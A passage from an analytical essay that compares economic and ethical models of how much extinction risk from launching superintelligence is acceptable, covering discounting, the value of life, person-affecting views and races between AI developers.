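| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If θ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is infinitely valuable and justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is partly why he concentrates on higher values of θ. At θ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, whereas halving the death rate raises it by 24.

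Longer lives matter more because the ceiling limits how good a year can be, not how many years people live. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year. The death rate accounts for 1%, and time preference minus the birth rate accounts for the other 1%. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. This alone would justify accepting a 25% risk.

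Patience increases the value of longer lives but reduces the value of wealth. Jones tests this by lowering the rate of time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. With infinite consumption and θ = 2, the break-even risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if they halve.

Part of this effect comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and his planner counts the additional people. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* supposes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is then 52% if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if the value of each extra person falls even faster. Jones replies to a similar worry with an example in which the number of births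 each year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then only doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would still accept a risk of up to 50%.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that takes over all important decisions. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it grows by between 5% and 40% a year if the AI is aligned, while a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. The planner is indifferent when

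W0 = (1 − p) · WA

where W0 is welfare under ordinary growth, WA is welfare under an aligned AI, and p is the probability of misalignment. The tolerable risk is therefore 1 − W0/WA, which is again a break-even risk. The table shows it for two growth rates and four discount rates.

| θ | Growth with AI | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 68% | 40% | 20% | 13% |
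| 1 | 30% | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.0002% | 0.0006% | 0.0009% | 0.0009% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner's preferred example has θ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. Their table and later discussion put the tolerable risk in this case at a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%. One passage mistakenly gives it as 0.0028%.

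The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is consistent with refusing an immediate risk of 0.3%, because both limits come from the discount rate. At 3% a year, everything that happens after 196 years makes up only 0.28% of the total value of the future. A planner who doubts that later generations matter so little has a reason to reject the 196-year limit, and perhaps the 3% rate as well.

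The limits are lower still if the danger never goes away. Growiec and Prettner also consider a yearly risk that rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum. In the preferred example, the planner accepts the AI only if that maximum is at most about 0.009% a year. If the yearly risk instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI.

### Patience and immediate risk

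Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, because the benefits of fast growth build up over decades and a patient planner gives more weight to the future. In their table, this is true only if θ is 1 or less. At θ = 1 and 30% growth, the tolerable risk rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%.

At θ = 1.5, the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility has a ceiling at this θ, and an economy growing at 1.75% a year eventually approaches it even without AI. The utility gain from AI is therefore temporary and matters little to a very patient planner, while extinction would end people's whole future. At θ = 1 utility has no ceiling, so the gain from AI keeps growing forever.

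An extremely impatient planner also tolerates less risk, because even rapid growth takes some years to make people much richer. At θ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the planner accepts the most risk when the discount rate is about 3.6%.

### How good it is to be alive

Jones uses nearly the same utility function as Growiec and Prettner, but at θ = 2 their limits differ by a factor of thousands. Most of the difference comes from ū, the constant that determines the value of being alive. Jones adjusts ū for each θ so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, the lowest consumption a person can survive on, and measure consumption in multiples of that level.

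Their tables are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. If that represents typical consumption of $47,000 a year in a rich country, subsistence would be $1 a year. The next table shows the implied value of a year of life and the preferred example recalculated with Jones's value.

| θ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner's table | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
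|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 8% |

A value of 430 is far higher than government safety decisions imply. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). For someone with 40 years left, this is 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life, or nearly 8 if later years are discounted at 3%. At 430, the same person's remaining life would be worth almost a billion dollars. The 0.28% limit therefore depends on valuing life about a hundred times as highly as these agencies do.

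Jones's calibration has the opposite problem. At θ = 2, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Jones estimates that living standards in the United States are about 50 times those in the least developed countries, so the model would rate the lives of many people there as worse than death, though they plainly don't see their lives that way.

If utility instead reaches zero at one-fiftieth of American consumption, the tolerable risk in the preferred example is about 9% when θ is 1.5 and 1% when θ is 2. This threshold is probably still too high, since people in the poorest countries find life well worth living, and lowering it would reduce the tolerable risk further. But it already makes a year of life worth 12 years of consumption when θ is 1.5 and 49 when θ is 2, more than the official figures support. No single utility curve of this kind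 fits both the safety choices of rich countries and the value of life in poor ones. If wealth is the only benefit, limits between 1% and 16% are easier to defend than either 0.28% or 0.0012%, though the evidence can't narrow the range much further.

### Why Bostrom's limits are so much higher

Bostrom's 97% is about 350 times the 0.28% in Growiec and Prettner's example. The next table replaces their assumptions with his, using formulas from both models. It keeps θ at 1.5 and growth with AI at 30%. In the rows with longer lives, the planner counts only people now alive, and a successful launch cuts their yearly death rate from 2.5% to 1 in 1,400.

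| Benefit of success | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Discount rate | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 430 | 3% | 0.28% |
| Faster growth | 6 | 3% | 16% |
| Faster growth and longer lives | 430 | 3% | 44% |
| Faster growth and longer lives | 6 | 3% | 54% |
| Longer lives only | any | 3% | 44% |
| Longer lives only | any | 0% | 97% |

Adding longer lives raises the limit from 0.28% to 44%, even if a year of life is still valued very highly, because the gain and the loss are now both years of life. Growth then adds little or nothing. Jones's second model gives the same result. If consumption stays constant with or without AI, and the planner ignores births and discounting, his formula reduces to 1 − m1/m0, which is Bostrom's break-even risk.

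The ceiling on utility matters mainly when wealth is the only benefit. In the main version of Bostrom's model, utility has no ceiling because the health studies he draws on put γ, risk aversion over years of life, well below 1. Each extra year adds less utility than the one before, but enough extra years can still justify a large risk.

Growiec and Prettner treat AI's potential to save lives as a reduction in the background risk of human extinction, and argue that this risk is far too small to matter compared with the danger from AI. Counting only natural risks, humanity's expected lifespan is probably at least a few hundred thousand years. But individuals die at a rate of nearly 1% a year, and the AI in Jones's model halves that rate. If births stayed the same and the planner counted everyone alive at each date, cutting individual mortality from 1% to 0.5% would raise the limit in Growiec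 and Prettner's preferred example from 0.28% to about 17%.

The ability to wait explains much less of the gap. Jones notes that delay may be worthwhile while safety work is still reducing the risk, and that his calculations assume no further reduction is possible. If safety work instead removes a tenth of the risk each year, the launch threshold in Growiec and Prettner's example is about 0.08%, and their break-even risk is 0.28%. With the same 3% discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, Bostrom's threshold is 15% and his break-even risk is 44%. Both of his figures are between 150 and 200 times theirs.

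The models also differ in which losses from delay they include. In Growiec and Prettner's main calculations, welfare depends on how much humanity consumes and whether it survives, not on which people are alive. If someone dies of old age and a newborn takes their place, welfare stays the same. The 62 million deaths in each year of waiting, which are Bostrom's main reason for hurrying, therefore don't reduce welfare in these calculations.

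## Whose lives are counted

The accepted risk depends heavily on whose losses during the wait are counted. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the launch threshold is 18.6% in Bostrom's simplest model, but about 1% for a planner who cares only about humanity's long-run survival. Discounting, quality of life and moderate risk aversion all have smaller effects.

### If only humanity's survival counts

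The planner in Binder's 2021 model wants humanity to survive long enough for an aligned superintelligence to protect it permanently. Until launch, humanity faces a background extinction rate of λ a year from other causes. One person's death during the wait makes no difference to this planner as long as humanity survives.

Humanity survives a wait of t years with probability e^(−λt), so the overall chance of success is

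S(t) = e^(−λt) · (1 − p(t))

With the risk falling as before, p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt), the derivative is

S′(t) = e^(−λt) · [r · p − λ · (1 − p)]

The first term in the brackets is the safety gained by waiting. The second is the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The two are equal when

p* = λ / (λ + r)

If λ is 0.1% a year and the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.9%. Starting from a 50% risk, the planner waits 38 years, and humanity's chance of success is 95%. Launching after 9.4 years, the best date for people now alive, would lower that chance to 81%. But at a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about 61% of people now alive would die during the 38 years.

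Estimates of λ vary widely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural disasters is below 1 in 870,000. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adds up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for several dangers, and some of those estimates include permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. The thresholds and waits below follow from the formula.

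| Dangers included | λ per year | p* if risk falls by 1% a year | p* if 10% | p* if 50% | Wait from 50% risk, at 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters only | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0002% | 102 years |
| Also nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.004% | 71 years |
| Also engineered pandemics and other new technologies | 0.09% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.13% | 39 years |
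| Stern Review's figure | 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.14% | 38 years |

The third row spreads Ord's estimates for the century evenly over its years. This planner would accept an 18.6% risk only if λ were about 2.4% a year, which would make extinction within a century 91% likely.

The lowest thresholds again depend on the assumption that research can remove nearly all the risk. If 1% of the risk can never be removed, the threshold for λ = 0.1% and 10% progress rises from 0.9% to 1.9%, and if 10% can never be removed, it rises to 10.8%. If safety work achieves nothing, the planner should launch immediately at any risk short of certain extinction, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway.

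### The case for very long delays

Binder's planner is indifferent to when success comes, even though a later start could mean fewer lives in total. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 people at a time. On that estimate, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

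Bostrom uses this to argue for safety over speed, although it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. He concludes that someone who wants to maximise the total well-being of all present and future people should accept a delay of more than ten million years for that reduction.

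Such a delay would be acceptable, but it isn't needed. If the future would last a billion years, there is no background risk, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best wait starting from a 50% risk is about 170 years. By then the risk is about one in a hundred million, and the benefit of another year of safety work is smaller than the loss of a year of that future.

The argument also requires very little discounting. If the planner discounts future lives at rate ρ, and life before launch is negligible compared with what follows, the threshold becomes (λ + ρ)/(λ + ρ + r). For λ = 0.1% and 10% progress, the threshold is 5% at a discount rate of 0.5% and 23% at 3%. Someone who counts every future person but discounts at 3% would therefore accept more risk than someone who counts only living people and doesn't discount.

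Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, a disaster he compared in scale to world poverty and disease. If some could live that long, they would have a strong interest in both avoiding extinction and speeding up technology, and would have to balance the two. His 2026 model calculates that balance.

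One commenter on the LessWrong version of the 2026 paper defended giving priority to existing people. The commenter argued that if more than 10^23 potential people count equally, the billions now alive count for almost nothing, and that no morality with this implication is acceptable. Another commenter replied that, under the person-affecting view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on the slightest chance of immortality.

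Both objections have force against the extreme versions of each view. It is reasonable to give special weight to people who exist, as parents do with their own children, and still give some weight to everyone else. The second objection is weaker where no such gamble was available, but it is correct that the view would permit a generation to gamble if it could gain enough years for itself, because the loss of all later generations would not count against the gamble.

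### Whether speed makes humanity safer

McAleese's estimates give a planner who cares about humanity's survival little reason to hurry, even if superintelligence would protect people from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage. McAleese put the risk from a launch in 2022 at 50% and guessed that safety research would reduce it by about one percentage point a year. The other dangers add only 0.003 points a year, so a year's delay reduces the AI risk by about 300 times as much as it increases the risk from them.

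New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen technologies and 1 in 50 for other human-caused dangers. Together these total about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese therefore leaves open whether delaying superintelligence would reduce total risk.

But whether to wait another year depends on how much other risk that year adds and how much AI risk it removes. Spread over a century, 8% is less than 0.1 points a year, under a tenth of the annual reduction in AI risk that McAleese expects from safety research. With those figures, a planner should wait the full 50 years until the AI risk reaches zero. The case for hurrying is stronger if much of the 8% falls in a few years, for example just after a dangerous biological technique becomes widely available. An aligned superintelligence that arrived first could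 help people through that period. McAleese's alternative is to slow the other dangerous technologies too, while speeding up protective ones, which would preserve time for AI safety research.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general argument for speed. They assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. People may now know enough to destroy themselves but not enough to protect themselves. If technology stopped advancing, they would face the same yearly risk forever and eventually die out. Moving through a dangerous stage twice as fast would halve the time spent in it and, if the total risk is small, roughly halve that risk.

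Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. If their risk aversion over consumption, θ, is above 1, the yearly risk in the main model can rise at first and later fall fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. This requires that spending all the gains from growth on safety would reduce the danger.

In the paper's worked example, θ is 1.5 and the yearly risk today is 0.1%, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain compared with what ten years of safety work could achieve before a launch. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching after 10 years means accepting a 17% risk, compared with 6% after 20 years.

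The main result also concerns dangers that come from living with a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when the danger comes from introducing the technology, faster progress can raise, lower or not change the total risk. In another of their examples, protection improves with time, however fast technology advances, and acceleration cuts the chance of survival to zero. A superintelligence launch resembles that example if safety research takes a set number of years.

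In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high. This is a good reason not to treat permanent stagnation as safe. It is a much weaker reason to launch superintelligence earlier, because the 2024 results assume balanced progress across all technologies and sensible safety policy. A race to build superintelligence could violate both assumptions.

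### Differences among people now alive

The person-affecting view also gives different people different answers. Someone with a constant death rate of m a year would launch once the risk fell to (m − m1)/(m + r), where m1 is their annual death rate after launch and r is the annual rate at which the risk falls. This assumes that they don't discount the future and expect life to be equally good after launch. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

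| Expected years left without a launch | Yearly chance of dying | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 2.5% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 1.7% | 13% | 12.7 years |

Actual death rates make the conflict sharper. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch. They would lose almost nothing from a short delay, so they would accept no risk of catastrophe to launch today. They would accept more risk as they got older.

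If people discount the future, their present quality of life also matters, because those whose lives would improve most accept a higher risk of catastrophe. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

Without discounting, a planner who weights everyone equally can use the average death rate to decide whether to launch now. Suppose one person in ten can expect 10 more years and everyone else 60. The average death rate is 2.5%, so the risk threshold for launching now is again 18.6%. People with 10 years left would choose a far higher threshold, and everyone else would choose one well below 18.6%.

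### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since people with bad lives have less to lose and may gain more, and the old and sick can't wait for a safer launch. In the example above, giving double weight to the people with 10 years left would raise the threshold from 18.6% to 23%.

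Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, which Bostrom says narrows the gap in average remaining years but doesn't close it, so poor people tend to have less time to wait.

The argument also depends on what counts as being badly off. If it means having few years left, the old get priority, which favours launching sooner. If it means having lived only a short time so far, the young get priority, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the second standard. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived less so far.

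He prefers to compare whole lifespans. He suggests that in rich countries, people around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and people over 80 have already outlived the average. This again favours launching sooner, though he is unsure about poor countries, where many children die young.

All these comparisons rank people by how they would fare without a launch. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how their lives turn out. If a launch fails, the children it kills have the shortest lives, and a child who dies at 5 is much worse off than someone who dies of old age at 85. Giving priority to the shortest completed lives could therefore favour waiting, even if the children had good prospects beforehand.

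The "full cup" view also favours waiting. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living much longer adds little. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before 70 without a launch, and about 39 with a safe one. If later years count for nothing and life is no better after launch, the break-even risk is only 9%, compared with 97% in the simplest model. If life is twice as good after launch, the break-even risk is 54%. An 80-year-old who accepts the view has little to lose from a launch, so a planner who gives priority to people with unfilled cups will give most weight to the interests of the young.

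Bostrom replies that people confuse old age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, pain and loneliness. A healthy 75-year-old with friends, family and a long future would have every reason to want to go on living. He also points to the hospital patients over 80 who would give up very little time for better health. This is a convincing argument against a sharp limit at 70. But the patients were valuing the next year of an ordinary life, so the study can't show that life after 700 years would be worth as much to a person as life in their seventies.

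### Wishes for family and for humanity

People also care about things that QALYs leave out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out. If each thought only of themselves, a grandmother who can expect 10 more years would accept a 48% risk of catastrophe, and a grandson who can expect 60 would accept 13%. If each cared equally about both, they would agree on about 35%. Concern for family can therefore reduce disagreement without changing the average much.

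Nothing similarly offsets a wish for humanity to survive. One forum commenter objected that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a disaster, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Under a person-affecting model that counts only welfare, this would be no loss. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that dealing with them would require analysing which launch dates minimise existential risk, which he had left for later work. He added that governments behave more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they value all possible future people equally.

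He is probably right about governments, but living people's wishes can change the result without being that impartial. Suppose each person regards humanity's extinction as a loss equal to B years of their own life, in addition to their own death. Ignoring other causes of extinction, the threshold for an immediate launch becomes

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r + r · m1 · B)

At 10% progress, setting B to 40 years lowers the threshold only from 18.6% to 18.2%, while 1,400 years lowers it to 10.3% and 14,000 years to 2%. The threshold also falls during the wait, because people become less likely to live until the launch but still want humanity to survive it. If the risk starts at 50%, a planner with a B of 1,400 years would wait 17 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 8.3%.

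Nobody has measured B. Critics who doubt that B is large pointed to falling birth rates and weak climate policies. One cited a survey in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked a simple question. This evidence suggests that most people wouldn't sacrifice much of their ordinary lives for distant generations. It is weaker evidence about whether they would give up part of an extra thousand years of life.

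### Choosing between the two views

Someone unsure whether future people count could estimate the value of each launch date on both views, then average the two values, weighting each by the probability that the view is right. With 10^23 potential lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance that future people count equally would outweigh the 8 billion people now alive. This person would then accept about a 1% risk of catastrophe, even if they were almost certain of the person-affecting view. Many people distrust a method that lets such an unlikely view determine the result.

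Simply following the more likely view has a different fault, because a small change in confidence near 50% would move the accepted risk from 1% to 19%.

A compromise is to score each launch date on each view as a share of the best result possible on that view, then average the scores. The results below assume a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with λ at 0.1%.

| Probability that future people count equally | Best wait | Risk at launch |
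|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 10% | 10 years | 17% |
| 50% | 14.5 years | 11% |
| 90% | 28 years | 2.6% |
| 100% | 38 years | 0.9% |

This scoring is arbitrary because, by design, it ignores how much more is at stake on one view than on the other. But the planner doesn't need precise probabilities to find a reasonable compromise. Any launch between about 13 and 19 years from now, at a risk between 13% and 7%, comes within 10% of the best result on each view.

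A compromise is easier when safety work lowers the risk quickly. If the risk halves every year, the person-affecting planner waits 3.9 years and the planner who cares only about humanity's survival waits 8.4. Choosing the later date would reduce the expected years of life of people now alive by about 7%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the first planner launches today at a 50% risk of catastrophe and the second waits 170 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead.

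Bostrom has suggested treating the person-affecting view as one member of a "moral parliament", in which more plausible views have more influence. The members could bargain with each other. For example, they might agree to a later launch in return for much more research on ageing, since people now alive would lose less by waiting if they lived longer.

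## Developers with rivals, private interests and no consent

The launch dates so far are optimal for a planner who weighs everyone's interests and has no competitors. In practice, a company or government would probably make the decision. It would care most about its own survival and success, a rival might launch first, and most of the people at risk would have no say. Self-interest and rivalry can each make a developer accept a much higher risk than the planner would. The lack of consent raises the separate question of whether a good expected outcome is enough to justify a launch.

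### Developers who put themselves first

Binder's planner cares only about humanity's survival and launches when the risk falls to λ/(λ + r), where λ is humanity's background extinction rate. Binder points out that most real actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals. For them, the same formula applies with their own hazard in place of λ. This hazard is higher because many things that would destroy a person or a country would leave humanity alive.

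If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year and λ is 0.1%, the planner launches when the risk falls to 0.9%. A government that fears nuclear war and puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1% would launch at 8.7%. A person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying would launch at 19.2%.

Impatient investors have a similar effect. Suppose a company discounts future profits at 10% a year, gives no weight to other people's deaths, and expects a launch to earn far more than everything before it. It would launch once the risk fell to 49% if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, or to 12.6% if safety work halves the risk each year.

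Binder also warns that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. If the technique lowers the risk enough for a selfish developer to launch, but not enough for a launch to be good for humanity, the developer may launch too early.

Publishing a safety technique that leads a developer to launch earlier does harm only if something would have stopped the developer during the longer wait. Suppose the risk is 25% and falls by 10% a year, and a selfish developer will launch once it reaches 19.2%, in two and a half years. If somebody publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 18% overnight, the developer launches today, but at a risk of 18% instead of 19.2%, so humanity is slightly safer. If a treaty due in two years would have banned any launch above a 1% risk, however, publication would raise the risk at launch from 1% to 18%.

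### A rival who might launch first

Neither Binder nor Bostrom includes a competitor in the calculations, so this extension is only an illustration. Suppose a rival launches at a constant yearly rate κ. If κ is 1, the rival has a 63% chance of launching within a year. Let v be how much a rival's launch is worth to the developer, as a share of what the developer's own successful launch would be worth to it. The value of v depends on how likely the rival's system is to kill everyone and on how much the developer would benefit if it didn't.

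If the prize is so large that life before launch hardly matters, the best launch date comes when

r · p + κ · v = (m0 + ρ + κ) · (1 − p)

The left side has the gains from waiting, which are the added safety and the chance of benefiting from the rival's launch. The right side has the losses, because death, impatience or the rival may deprive the developer of its own launch. Solving for p gives

p* = (m0 + ρ + κ(1 − v)) / (m0 + ρ + κ + r)

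The table assumes that m0 + ρ is 5.5% a year and that safety work halves the risk every year. Without a rival, the threshold would be 7.4%.

| What the developer expects from a rival's launch | Threshold if κ = 0.2 | Threshold if κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success, as good as its own (v = 1) | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| Same risk as its own launch, success equally good | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Same risk as its own launch, success worth 10% less | 9.8% | 18% |
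| Half the value of its own success (v = 0.5) | 16% | 32% |
| Nothing (v = 0) | 27% | 60% |

An equally safe rival makes no difference to a developer that doesn't mind who wins, while a safer rival is a reason to wait. But if the developer values its own success even slightly more than an equally safe rival's, and κ is 1, the threshold more than doubles.

Two developers can have the same 32% risk threshold for different reasons. One might launch early to protect everyone because it thinks the rival's system has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Another might consider the rival perfectly safe but endanger everyone for its own advantage, because it would get only half as much from the rival's success as from its own. Outsiders who see only the early launch can't tell which motive is behind it, and the second developer may believe it is acting like the first.

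The constant rate κ also leaves out the rival's response. If two equally safe developers know each other's launch dates and both want to win, each gains by launching a day before the other. They then keep moving their dates earlier until both launch immediately, at any risk short of certain catastrophe.

### How much risk a race produces

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that respond to each other. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's system succeeds with probability equal to its s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it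 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s · e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(e · n), so the probability of disaster is

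1 − μ/(e · n)

or zero if μ is at least e · n. The next table applies this formula and the corresponding ones for teams that know more.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
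| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

A single team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only downside of precautions in the model is that they make a team less likely to win the race. All the risk in the table therefore comes from competition. Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but the model shows why merging teams or building trust between them could reduce the danger without any technical progress.

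Gan's model adds the time that developers could spend on safety. Three companies each choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. A faster company is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ends the prospects of all three. Gan assumes that racing companies take 18 months to get from automating programming to surpassing human experts and face a 75% probability of catastrophe, and compares this with slower development.

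| Who sets the pace | Cut in total hazard needed to accept another month's delay | Months of development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all three companies | 0.25% | 69 | 6% |
| Each company, with no prize for speed | 0.75% | 55 | 12% |
| Each company, racing for the prize | 8.3% | 18 | 75% |

The common rule maximises the companies' combined payoff. They discount the future by 0.25% a month, so another month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least that much. A company deciding alone counts only its own third of the damage, so it requires three times that reduction before it will wait. The prize for speed adds 7.5 percentage points to the required reduction.

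A planner with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year and a 3% discount rate would require a reduction of 0.46% a month in this model. That falls between the first two rows, so the planner would accept a risk between 6% and 12%. Rivalry therefore raises the accepted risk far more than counting deaths during the wait does.

The size of this effect depends on Gan's assumptions. The 75% risk from racing is an input, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. If racing carries only a 25% risk, the common rule lowers it to 4%. No strength of contest in the model would make companies race fast enough to finish in less than about 13 months.

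The model also supports a milder form of Binder's warning. If safety research were 25% more productive and the competing companies kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by developing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit, so the probability falls only to 66%.

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk less than a common rule would. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Gan also expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

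### When rivals hold back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that self-interested companies sometimes slow down without regulation. In their model, two firms watch each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

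Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and the safety threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances. Keeping level with the threshold then raises profits by 5% a year with no danger. Racing from that point adds another 5 percentage points a year, so both firms are worse off racing if the effective hazard is more than 5% a year.

Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, either racing or restraint can be stable at intermediate levels, and restraint is stable when the hazard is high. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

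The threshold for a low hazard depends on the firms' profits and on how fast safety improves, but not on the harm to anyone else. In the example, both firms would race at a constant hazard of 4% a year, which gives a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. They would be easier to restrain if they also counted the losses to everyone else.

Information about developers' capabilities and progress has opposite effects in these two models. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep adjusting their speed, while teams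 in Armstrong's choose their level of safety once. The case for openness looks stronger for companies that can change speed within weeks.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, better-paid unsafe development. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data didn't support the expected difference between these groups, or an effect of participants' general attitudes to risk. Unsafe choices depended more on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind.

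That is some evidence that people in a race don't respond to the level of risk as the formulas assume. However, each participant risked only their own result in a game, and people might be more careful if a mistake could kill everyone.

### A chance that everyone dies, or certain death for some

Unlike surgery, a launch endangers billions of people who can't refuse it. The forum commenter who compared a 97% risk with killing 97% of people made the same comparison for R%, the risk at launch in Bostrom's fuller models. In the first deal, a launch has an R% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise everyone gets a very long life. In the second, the launch is certain to kill R% of people, and everyone else gets the long life. If R is 18.6, the threshold in the simplest timing model with 10% progress, the second deal kills about 1.5 billion people.

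The deals are equally good if only the life expectancy of existing people counts and a fair lottery picks who dies in the second. Each person then has the same chance of dying and the same expected years of life in both. The commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations must consider the first deal worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children. Since the second deal is plainly horrific, the first must be too.

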